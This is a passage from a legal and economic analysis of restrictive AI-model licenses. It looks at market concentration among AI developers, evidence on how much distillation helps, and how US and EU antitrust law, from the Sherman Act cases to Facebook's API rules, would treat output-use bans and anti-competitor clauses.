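The developers' total revenue includes those customers, but the totals are hard to compare because the companies account for cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through cloud companies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $50 billion in October, or $70 billion by Anthropic's accounting method. Anthropic's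 annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

A full index would also need comparable figures for Google and the other developers, but the two companies alone set a minimum. If all developers together earn *T* billion dollars a year from AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute

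10,000 × (81² + 70²) / *T*²

to the index. This is above 1,800 whenever *T* is below about 252. The market is therefore highly concentrated by revenue unless the other developers together earn more than $101 billion a year, which would be more than Anthropic does.

The leading company can change even in a concentrated market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of its combined total with OpenAI, to $65 billion in July 2026. OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in August, and adjusting for the difference in accounting would not put it back in front. Both companies had competitive restrictions throughout, so OpenAI's restrictions did not keep it ahead of Anthropic. The restrictions may still have helped both companies stay ahead of their other competitors.

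Two 2025 surveys of corporate customers disagreed on which company was leading. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* gave Anthropic 32% of usage and OpenAI 25%. Andreessen Horowitz's survey gave OpenAI about 56% of spending, according to The Decoder. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

For open-weight models, researchers usually count downloads instead of sales. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen language models in February 2026, and 71.2 million for the next eight developers combined. Qwen's 68.3% share of these downloads contributes 4,669 to the index. The other eight developers add at least 125, the amount if their shares were equal, so the index is at least about 4,800. This is probably too high for the whole market, because the count appears to leave out Google,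 which had more downloads than Meta in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) included all kinds of models, such as image generators, and credited downloads to whoever uploaded the files. For models created in the year to August 2025, the ten largest shares produce a concentration index of only about 460, and smaller uploaders could add at most about 100 more. The largest uploader was a community that repackages other developers' models for use on ordinary computers, so the ranking credits it with downloads of models it did not train.

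| What counts as market share | Date | Source of the data | Index | Equivalent number of equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | Akimitsu | about 490 | 20 |
| Downloads of recent models of all kinds, by uploader | Year to August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues | 460 to 570 | about 20 |
| OpenRouter tokens, by developer | April 2026 | Borri and colleagues | 1,117 | 9 |
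| OpenRouter requests, by developer | April 2026 | Borri and colleagues | 1,565 | 6 |
| OpenRouter spending, by developer | April 2026 | Borri and colleagues | 3,436 | 3 |
| Language model downloads, nine developers | February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 4,800 to 5,700 | 2 |
| OpenRouter usage, by developer's country | July 2026 | Akimitsu | about 5,400 | 2 |

The last row groups developers by country. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter usage, and American developers had 33%. This split matters to a government worried about depending on another country, but a customer choosing between DeepSeek and Moonshot still has two competing suppliers.

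*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the concentration index for language model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The paper classifies the market as moderately concentrated, which was correct under the old US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated.

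In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). He pointed to at least five frontier developers whose models keep overtaking each other. Even five equal firms would exceed the government's own concentration threshold, but a snapshot of market shares doesn't show that the lead keeps changing.

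There is good evidence of competition among AI developers. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and models usually kept that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. However, the leading developers change more slowly than the leading models. In Borri and colleagues' data, only 35% of the ten models with the most spending were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers.

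### How much does distillation help?

An output-use ban can hold rivals back only if distillation works. An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), suggested that it worked less well than it seemed to. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming that the training data hardly covered, the models barely improved or got worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without most of its knowledge. Training on examples similar to a particular test improved results on that test, and using a better base model helped more than adding ChatGPT answers.

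DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly step-by-step solutions from its R1 model, and trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems it attempts. That version solved only 47.0%, which was 25.6 percentage points lower than the version trained on R1's solutions.

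The two results are compatible because DeepSeek started from much better base models and trained them on long worked solutions to problems whose answers it could check. It also owned the teacher model, R1, and could read all of its reasoning, which a rival buying answers through an API often cannot see.

In both experiments, the student models were much smaller than the most capable models of their time, so the results do not show how much distillation contributes to a frontier model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation central to six Chinese developers' work, but they do not measure its contribution either.

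Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of Chinese models' performance than many people in Washington would like to believe. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and considers Moonshot's work on cooperating agents its own achievement. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. His paper is a policy commentary rather than an experiment, but DeepSeek's results partly support it. R1-Zero, a predecessor trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same competition. However, DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train R1-Zero's base model contained text from OpenAI's models.

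The agencies and Fedasiuk may disagree less than it appears, because distillation could be central to how a company works and still be replaceable at a moderate cost. That cost determines how much a ban would affect concentration if rivals obeyed it, but there seems to be no good public estimate for a 2026 frontier model. To measure it, a developer would have to train the same model with and without a rival's answers. This would be expensive, and a developer accused of distillation has little reason to publish the result.

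### Microsoft before and after October 2025

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI allows a before-and-after comparison. Although it was a partnership agreement rather than a standard model license, it restricted a potential rival more directly than most licenses do. It limited Microsoft's right to independently pursue artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. On October 28, 2025, the companies announced a new agreement that lets Microsoft pursue it alone or with other partners.

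Microsoft had trained its own models under the old contract, including the small Phi models and the larger MAI-1-preview. Within weeks of the change, it set up a "superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. In April 2026 it offered customers its own models for transcribing speech and generating voices and images. But Borri and colleagues' calendar of major model releases, which runs to March 2026, lists no Microsoft model after Phi-4 in December 2024. Five months is a short time to build a frontier model, so the lack of one by then means little.

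The new agreement changed many other terms. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's restructured business and kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032, which reduced its need to build its own. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

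Microsoft set up the team quickly, which suggests that the old contract had kept it from doing something it wanted to do. It is less clear that the market would have had another frontier developer without the restriction. Microsoft might have preferred to rely on OpenAI anyway, and OpenAI might have received less money and computing power from Microsoft if it had not limited what Microsoft could build.

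### Who obeyed the clauses?

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears to have complied with the clauses. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays a report by The Information that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distill rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance's models. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies accuse ByteDance of distillation.

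If the report is right, ByteDance may have lost its place among China's leading developers by obeying an output-use ban. But this is one company, and it differs from its competitors in many other ways. The Verge reported in December 2023 that ByteDance had used OpenAI's API while developing its own language model, and OpenAI then suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance said it had removed GPT-generated data from its training data around mid-2023. Its motive for obeying the ban is also uncertain. Zhang may have respected the contract, or may have worried about losing access or about building a model that only imitated others.

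Thinking Machines also followed the leading American developers' terms, but it could learn from Kimi instead, so the bans did not keep it out of the market.

Other companies apparently ignored the bans, even when Anthropic added technical barriers. In June 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expected that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers, as the US agencies claim, the barriers were weaker than Chan expected.

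It is harder to tell whether hosts have obeyed Kimi K3's license. A cloud company that offers K3 may have an agreement with Moonshot, fall below the $20 million threshold, or be in breach. Such agreements are usually private, so a list of hosts does not show how many pay Moonshot or how much. It also leaves out any company that read the license and decided not to offer K3.

Llama's decline is weak evidence that customers avoid restricted models. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of tokens among OpenRouter's leading open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. They had data only for each month's ten most-used open models, so some people may still have been using Llama. Meta's user-count cap cannot easily explain a sudden fall in 2025, because it had been the same since 2023, including when Llama was the most popular open model. The disappointing reception of Llama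 4 and strong new models from DeepSeek and Alibaba are more likely causes.

Meta's decision to drop its output-use ban in July 2024 is a slightly better test. Llama's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face peaked at 44% the following month but had fallen to 11% by February 2026, even though Meta had not reinstated the ban. Meta lifted the ban when it released Llama 3.1, a popular new model, so the peak may have had nothing to do with the license. In addition, most derivatives adapt Llama's own weights, which the old license already allowed. The figures would not include a competing model trained on Llama's outputs if its developer had not declared that use.

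### Other causes of concentration

The market for open-weight downloads is concentrated even though its leader, Alibaba, relies little on competitive restrictions. Most of its Qwen models use the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and it became dominant by releasing many models in many sizes. Lambert and Brand found that six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as six other developers combined. A developer can evidently get far ahead without such clauses, at least when it gives its models away.

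Computing power is probably a larger obstacle to competing at the frontier than the clauses are. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current annualized revenue. A startup free to train on Claude's answers would still need to raise a great deal of money to serve as many customers as Anthropic does. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, which gives them an advantage that does not come from license terms.

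The supply of computing equipment is far more concentrated than the use of models. Akimitsu finds a concentration index of 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, because TSMC does about 90% of it. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Korinek and Vipra think leading developers have an advantage in getting scarce chips and researchers. These bottlenecks affect every developer, but they add to that advantage.

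US chip controls make it especially hard to isolate the clauses' effect on Chinese developers. The controls raise the cost of training and running large models in China, which may hold Chinese developers back and also make distillation more attractive to them. If a Chinese developer falls behind, the cause may be a lack of chips, a lack of good training data, or both. Chinese models still had about two-thirds of OpenRouter's usage in July 2026, so neither the controls nor the output-use bans kept them out of that part of the market.

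Even a high index would not prove that the leading developers have market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. The growing concentration of OpenRouter spending fits that explanation, since customers there can switch models easily and many still pay several times the price of an open model. The growing concentration also fits the view that output-use bans keep good, cheap substitutes off the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such bans while spending became more concentrated, so there is no similar group of leading developers without bans to compare them with.

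The available data therefore do not show whether the bans caused any of the increase, whether ByteDance fell behind because it did not distill, or whether Moonshot would have kept K3 closed without its hosting rule. A developer could provide better evidence by allowing customers to train on the outputs of one model while keeping the ban for a similar one. If rivals' models improved no faster after the change, the ban probably had little effect, either because distillation added little or because rivals were already ignoring the ban.

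## When does antitrust law condemn a restrictive license?

Anyone who challenges a license term under antitrust law normally has to prove that it harms competition, so the lack of evidence about the clauses' effects would matter in court. The other requirements depend on whether they are challenging an agreement or a single firm's conduct.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. Similarly, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, and Article 102 covers abuse by a dominant firm.

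A license is a contract, so Section 1 can apply to an anti-competitor clause even if the developer is fairly small. A developer with monopoly power could face claims under both Section 1 and Section 2 for the same clause. But Anthropic acted alone when it held back some of Claude's research skills in training, so only Section 2 could apply to that decision.

### The rule of reason

Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing among competitors. They judge most license terms under the rule of reason, which asks whether a term harms competition on the whole. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the challenger must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition in a defined market. The defendant must then show that the restraint benefits competition. If the defendant succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing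 that less restrictive means would achieve the same benefit. Courts follow a similar sequence under Section 2, once the challenger has proved monopoly power.

A developer's market share can depend heavily on how a court defines the market, which should include whatever customers would switch to if prices rose slightly. Suppose customers spend $100 million on access to language models, $20 million of it for programming. A developer that earns $12 million from programming and $3 million from everything else has 60% of the programming market but only 15% of the broader one. Which share applies depends on whether programmers would accept another developer's general-purpose model.

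A case against Alder usually fails at the next step, proving market power, because customers who dislike its terms can switch to the suppliers of the other 85% of the market. Birch probably has enough market power for a Section 1 case, but it may not have a monopoly. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. European courts generally presume that a firm with a lasting share of 50% or more is dominant, so Birch would be in a weaker position there.

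Birch could reply that its lead won't last. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026) treat barriers to entry as low if new competitors are likely to arrive within one or two years and prevent a firm from using market power. Birch's argument is serious because xAI caught up with the market leaders quickly. It would be less convincing if Birch had kept its 60% share through several generations of models.

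### Two cases on harm to competition

In *Motion Picture Patents v. Universal Film* (1917), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a restriction on the use of a patented mechanism that fed film through a projector. The patent's owner had let a manufacturer sell projectors containing the mechanism on the condition that buyers used them only with films leased from the owner's licensees. When a New York theater showed Universal's films on one of these projectors, the owner sued for patent infringement. The Court held that the patent covered the mechanism, not the films, and worried that such conditions would give the owner power over the whole film industry.

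The Court was deciding the scope of a patent, so nobody had to prove market power. Copyright misuse grew out of the same idea. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, reasoning that an owner who may keep an invention out of use altogether may also allow its use on a condition. AI developers can make the same argument, since they could keep their weights private.

Microsoft made a related argument in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001). Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. Microsoft's license prohibited computer makers from removing the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, or changing the screens that appeared when a computer first started. They could still add Netscape's rival browser, but most left it out to avoid the confusion and support calls that came with two browsers. Microsoft feared that Netscape's browser would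 become a platform for programs that could run on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace.

Microsoft argued that it was only exercising its copyright in Windows. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this argument, comparing it to a claim that people can't be liable for how they use their own baseball bats. The court accepted one restriction, a ban on automatically starting another interface in place of the Windows desktop, because that replacement would have drastically altered Microsoft's work. It held the others illegal under Section 2.

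The government had to prove only that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have contributed significantly to keeping its monopoly, not that Netscape would have succeeded without it. That standard would help someone challenging Birch's clause, because nobody can show which startup would have become an important rival.

However, both cases involved terms that kept a competitor's product away from customers. The clauses in AI licenses do not forbid customers from using other models, so someone who pays for Claude may also pay for Gemini. A rival that cannot train on Birch's answers is no worse off than if Birch had never sold access.

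The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission make this kind of comparison in the August 2016 draft of their *Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, which describes a company that licenses inventory software to hospitals and medical practices for specified uses only. The agencies would be unlikely to object, because the company has only divided up the use of its own program. They would look more closely if the license kept customers from developing competing programs. An anti-competitor clause falls between these two cases. Its terms limit only the use of the developer's model, but a startup whose main product depends on Birch may give up its own model rather than risk a suspension.

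### The guidelines and their safe harbors

Under the final US guidelines of January 2017, the agencies treat intellectual property like other property, do not presume that it creates market power, and regard licensing as generally good for competition (U.S. Department of Justice, *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property*, 2017). They also offer a "safety zone" from antitrust challenge. The agencies will not normally challenge a restraint if it is not anticompetitive on its face and the licensor and its licensees together have no more than 20% of each market the restraint significantly affects (Mondaq, *DOJ and FTC Issue New Antitrust Guidelines for Licensing of Intellectual Property*).

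The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), which took effect on May 1, 2026, exempts most technology licenses from Article 101 if the parties are competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%, or if they are not competitors and each has a share of up to 30%. A license outside these limits is not presumed illegal in Europe or the United States, but it needs individual assessment.

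Alder can exceed the limits despite its 15% share. Suppose its own coding assistant earns 5% of all revenue from coding assistants, and assistants that customers have built on its model earn another 20%. Under the US test, Alder and its licensees together have 25% of that market. Alder's technology also has a 25% share under the European method, which counts all sales of products that contain it. A license to a competing coding startup would therefore fall outside both safe harbors.

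The 2026 revision kept the previous European thresholds but changed some of the rules around them:

- A developer that grows past a threshold keeps the exemption for three more calendar years, up from two. If Birch first passed 30% in 2027, its existing licenses could stay exempt until the end of 2030, when its current models would probably be obsolete.
- As Van Bael & Bellis (2026), a law firm, points out, a company with "real and concrete possibilities" of entering the market now counts as a potential competitor, without reference to a price increase. More licenses may therefore fall under the stricter 20% limit.
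- The guidelines now cover licenses for some protected databases.

The US guidelines have not changed, and Cadwalader, another law firm, described them as still current in early 2026. In February the US agencies asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. Pillsbury reports that the topics included joint licensing and conditional dealing.

The European exemption may not cover AI models. It applies to patents, software copyright and secret know-how, among other rights, but published weights are not secret and copyright may not protect them. The guidelines also exclude software that a company merely distributes to users who click "I agree", but include software that a licensee builds into its product or substantially develops further. An ordinary API contract looks more like the sale of a service, which would fall under separate European rules for supply agreements.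 Those rules also use a 30% threshold, but they do not exempt a promise not to make competing products if it lasts indefinitely or for more than five years.

If the technology rules do apply, an agreement between competitors loses the whole exemption when it restricts either side's research or the licensee's use of its own technology. A license with Lasercomb's 99-year ban on developing rival software would clearly lose the exemption. A license that restricts the use of a model's outputs might not, because the European Commission protects independent research, and a model trained on Birch's answers is arguably not independent of Birch.

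Under a second safe harbor in the Commission's guidelines, Article 101 is unlikely to prohibit a license without such serious restrictions if at least four independent technologies compete with the licensed one. Ryan Baasch, a White House official, counts at least five frontier developers, which would just meet this condition if customers regard the other four as real alternatives. But the Commission can also withdraw the exemption when similar restrictions cover more than half of a market. Alder's modest share would therefore protect it less if most of its competitors used the same clause.

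### How the clauses would fare

| Clause | Alder, 15% | Birch, 60% | Where the two cases part |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-count cap | Lawful | Probably lawful as a license term | Possibly nowhere, since harm is hard to show in either case |
| Revenue threshold | Lawful | Usually lawful, depending on the fee | Market power, if the fee also covers rivals' products |
| Output-use ban | Probably lawful | Uncertain | Market power |
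| Anti-competitor clause | Probably lawful | At greatest risk | Market power |

Birch's user-count cap would exclude a few very large companies and leave everyone else free to compete. The cap amounts to refusing those companies a license. McDermott's *FTC and DOJ Update Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* quotes the US agencies' view that antitrust law generally does not punish a firm for refusing to assist its competitors.

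A revenue threshold that triggers a paid license is mostly a way to set a price. The European guidelines generally accept software royalties based on the number of users, and they also accept duties to display the licensor's name, such as those in Meta's and Moonshot's licenses. Birch would have an antitrust problem if it charged hosting companies a share of all their revenue, because they would then have to pay Birch whenever they sold a competitor's model. Moonshot counts all revenue toward its threshold, but it does not necessarily charge fees on all revenue.

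Birch's output-use ban could plausibly harm competition by making it more expensive for rivals to catch up. But protecting the incentive to invest is a legitimate justification, so the case would probably depend on whether Birch could protect that incentive by less restrictive means, such as selling training rights or ending the ban after a time. Birch would find it especially hard to justify the ban for a model it had already replaced.

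The broad anti-competitor clause is harder to defend because it also restricts customers such as the coding startup, which pays for every answer. OpenAI and Google use narrower terms, which suggests that a developer can protect its investment without such a broad clause. The startup would still have to show that Birch's clause harmed competition, not only the startup's own business.

### Can safety justify a restriction?

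Birch might defend its clause by arguing that having fewer competitors makes AI safer. The main obstacle to this defense is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court did not deny that this could sometimes happen. It held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant must justify a restraint by showing that it helps competition in some way, not by arguing that competition is harmful.

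If Birch said that rivals must not catch up because a race between developers is dangerous, it would be making the engineers' argument. Anthropic's original reason for Fable 5's hidden limit, that the model might speed up less careful developers, comes close to this. Birch would do better to point to a specific hazard, for example by showing that copies distilled from its model help users make biological weapons because they have lost the original's refusals. It could then say that it was restricting a dangerous use of its product and did not object to competition itself.

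Even this argument fits awkwardly into the rule of reason. In *Microsoft*, the court gave greater efficiency and greater consumer appeal as examples of acceptable justifications. A safer model may appeal to consumers, but most of the people a biological weapon would kill are not Birch's customers. A judge could accept that the clause protects those people and still find that protecting them does not benefit competition.

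*Professional Engineers* concerned an agreement among members of a whole profession, whereas a developer's license leaves other developers free to set their own terms. This difference makes harm to competition harder to prove, but if a challenger does prove it, the safety defense is not obviously any stronger. Alder would rarely need the defense, because challengers would usually fail to show that it has market power. Birch would need it, and the Supreme Court's reasoning contains no exception for a powerful firm that decides its market is safer with less competition.

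Birch would also have to explain why a narrower rule was not enough. In *IBM v. United States* (1936), IBM required customers who leased its tabulating machines to use only IBM's punch cards, because poor cards could cause errors. The Supreme Court replied that IBM could tell customers what specifications the cards had to meet. Similarly, Birch could let customers train on its outputs if the resulting models passed specified safety tests. Birch could object that a card is much easier to test than a model, and that weights cannot be recalled once someone has published them. Those objections are reasonable for a model with dangerous biological knowledge, but they do not justify banning the startup's small model that ranks pieces of code.

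European law leaves slightly more room for safety justifications. The European Commission accepts that even a serious restriction may fall outside Article 101 if the product's dangers make it objectively necessary. But the licensor's own opinion is not enough to establish the danger. In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), a dominant maker of nail guns claimed that it had kept rival nails off the market because they were unsafe. The court pointed out that Britain had laws and authorities to deal with dangerous products, and Hilti had not asked the authorities to act. Birch would have a stronger case in a country where no authority had the power to stop the sale of a dangerous model.

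### Has anyone challenged a clause?

No public complaint or inquiry since the start of 2025 appears to have targeted an AI developer's anti-competitor clause, though competition authorities may have received confidential complaints. White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, which reviews US antitrust policy up to late 2025, mentions none. The Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 staff report examined the partnerships between cloud companies and OpenAI or Anthropic, including their exclusivity rights. Andrew Ferguson, who soon became the commission's chair, supported most of the report but advised readers to skip its section on possible future harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism". In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered a review of the commission's earlier investigations to make sure none unduly burdened AI innovation.

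The US government is even less likely to challenge an output-use ban now that its security agencies have urged developers to act against distillation. Private companies can sue for three times their losses, but a startup would have to pay for expert evidence on the market and might lose its supplier long before a judgment.

The closest known inquiry is the European Commission's investigation, opened in December 2025, into Meta's new terms for business tools on its messaging service, WhatsApp. The terms barred companies whose main service was AI from using the tools to offer a chatbot. Meta offers its own AI assistant in WhatsApp, so the terms kept competing assistants away from WhatsApp users, much as Microsoft's license kept Netscape off new computers.

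## When must a leading firm deal with its rivals?

Meta opened WhatsApp to other companies' AI assistants and later shut them out. An AI developer does something similar when it cuts off a customer that has become a competitor. In the United States, even a monopolist may usually cut off a competitor this way. European law is stricter, especially when a dominant firm built its service for others to use.

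### The right to refuse, and its exceptions

The American rule goes back to *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Colgate, the soap maker, would not sell to dealers who ignored the prices it recommended, and prosecutors charged it under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the charges because a manufacturer may choose its trading partners. But it limited this freedom to firms without "any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly", so later cases had to settle when a monopolist may refuse to deal.

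*Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951) concerned a newspaper that dominated advertising in Lorain, Ohio, until a radio station entered the market. The paper then refused advertisements from any local business that also advertised on the station, or seemed about to. Most businesses needed the paper more, so they stayed off the radio. The Supreme Court found that the paper had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act.

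Otter Tail Power supplied electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns wanted to run their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The towns had no other practical way to get electricity for those systems. In *Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the company had illegally used its control of the lines to keep the towns as retail customers.

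*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985) went further, because the refusal to deal harmed only a direct competitor. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski resorts in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The ticket was profitable for both companies and popular with skiers, but Aspen Skiing ended it. It then refused to sell Highlands its tickets even at the full retail price. The Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands because the jury could conclude that Aspen Skiing was giving up sales and goodwill to weaken a smaller rival.

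### How *Trinko* narrowed the exceptions

*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) is the main reason such claims now rarely succeed. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A New York law firm that was a customer of one competitor sued, claiming that Verizon had handled competitors' orders badly to drive away their customers. The Supreme Court held that the alleged conduct would not violate Section 2. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, and it did not sell the disputed services to the public. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 liability.

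The Court gave three policy reasons against forcing a firm to share with its rivals. A firm has less incentive to build something valuable if it must share it, and its rivals have less incentive to build their own. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they are poorly equipped to do. And companies that have to negotiate with each other may use the talks to collude.

The concern about incentives applies strongly to AI models, which cost a great deal to train. The other two concerns are weaker for a developer that already sells API access to the public at listed prices. A judge could order it to keep selling at those prices, which would leave the developer and its rival little to negotiate. But the developer might then raise its prices or charge rivals a special fee, and the judge would have to decide what price was reasonable.

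Lower courts have turned the facts of *Aspen Skiing* into a test, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021) sets out. The challenger must show that:

- the monopolist had dealt with the rival voluntarily, and presumably at a profit, before it stopped;
- it still sells the same product to similar customers;
- it gave up short-term profit for an anticompetitive purpose.

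A wish to hurt the rival is not enough. Some courts require that harming competition be the only conceivable reason for the refusal.

Some antitrust enforcers think the courts have limited refusal-to-deal claims too much. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, Kades objected to reading *Trinko* as requiring an earlier course of dealing, and complained of "ever-growing requirements" for such claims. Oddly, requiring earlier dealing makes a monopolist that never helps a rival safer from liability than one that helps for a while and stops.

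*FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) shows how hard it is to prove a loss of short-term profit. Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to cellular networks, and owns patents that every maker of such chips needs. It licensed the patents to phone makers but refused to license rival chipmakers. The trial court found that Qualcomm had a duty to license them, partly because it had once done so. The Ninth Circuit reversed. Under patent law, a patent owner that licenses a chipmaker generally can't also collect royalties from the phone makers that buy the chips, and Qualcomm earned more by licensing phone makers. Because Qualcomm had changed its policy to make more money, the court found no sacrifice of short-term profit.

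Qualcomm's rivals could also keep making chips, because Qualcomm did not enforce its patents against them. A startup cannot keep using a closed model once the developer cuts off its access. A refusal by an AI developer can therefore do more immediate damage than Qualcomm's did, but the test does not measure damage to the rival.

### Facebook's rules against competing apps

The closest American precedent for an anti-competitor clause is a set of rules that Facebook, now Meta, wrote for outside app developers. In 2010 it began to offer developers free APIs that connected their apps to its social network. One of them, Find Friends, let people who joined a new app see which of their Facebook friends already used it. The states that later sued alleged that Facebook at first welcomed competing apps, and that more than 10 million apps and websites had connected to it by May 2013, according to the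 D.C. Circuit's *State of New York, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023).

Facebook gradually tightened its rules for developers. In July 2011 it barred apps that ran inside the Facebook website from linking to or promoting apps on competing social platforms. In 2012 it forbade developers to export Facebook user data to a competing social network. In 2013 it extended the ban to any product or service that "replicates a core Facebook product or service" without its permission. This is much like Anthropic's ban on building any competing product, though Facebook's wording is narrower.

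Facebook enforced the rules by cutting off access. It blocked Vine, Twitter's video app, within hours of Vine's launch in January 2013. That December it cut off Circle, a local social network. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Circle's growth then fell from at least 600,000 new users a day to almost none. Facebook removed the rule against replicating its core products in December 2018. Two years later the FTC and 46 states sued, challenging both the rules and Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

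Judge James Boasberg dismissed both cases in June 2021, though he let the FTC file a new complaint. The FTC had offered no support for its claim that Facebook had more than 60% of the market. Boasberg also explained why the rules would generally have been lawful even for a monopolist. The FTC argued that the rules discouraged developers from adding features that might compete with Facebook, but he answered that Facebook had no duty to avoid discouraging them. Investors may hesitate to back a startup because they can't tell what Anthropic's clause covers, but on this reasoning their hesitation would not help the startup in court.

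In Boasberg's view, Facebook was free to block Vine because it had never given Vine access, but it might have broken the law when it cut off companies that had been using its APIs. The last such cutoff was in 2013, and the statute the FTC relied on allows an injunction only against a violation that is happening or about to happen, so no court decided whether a company like Circle had a good claim. An AI developer's former customers may therefore have a stronger claim than the outcome of the case suggests.

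### Refusing a rival or restricting a customer

The FTC also argued that Facebook had done more than refuse to deal. It said Facebook had made access conditional on not competing, and that *Lorain Journal* made such conditions illegal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument. Anyone can describe a refusal to serve competitors as an offer to serve them if they stop competing, so the FTC's rule would have abolished the right to refuse.

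In Boasberg's view, a firm could not interfere in a rival's dealings with other companies. The Lorain newspaper went beyond turning away the radio station's own advertisements and punished the station's customers. Facebook would have done something similar if it had denied API access to developers who built anything for other social networks. But the developer of a personality quiz could offer it on both Facebook and Google+, as long as the Facebook version did not link to the other one. Boasberg compared this to a newspaper that accepts advertisements from the radio station's customers but asks them not to mention the station.

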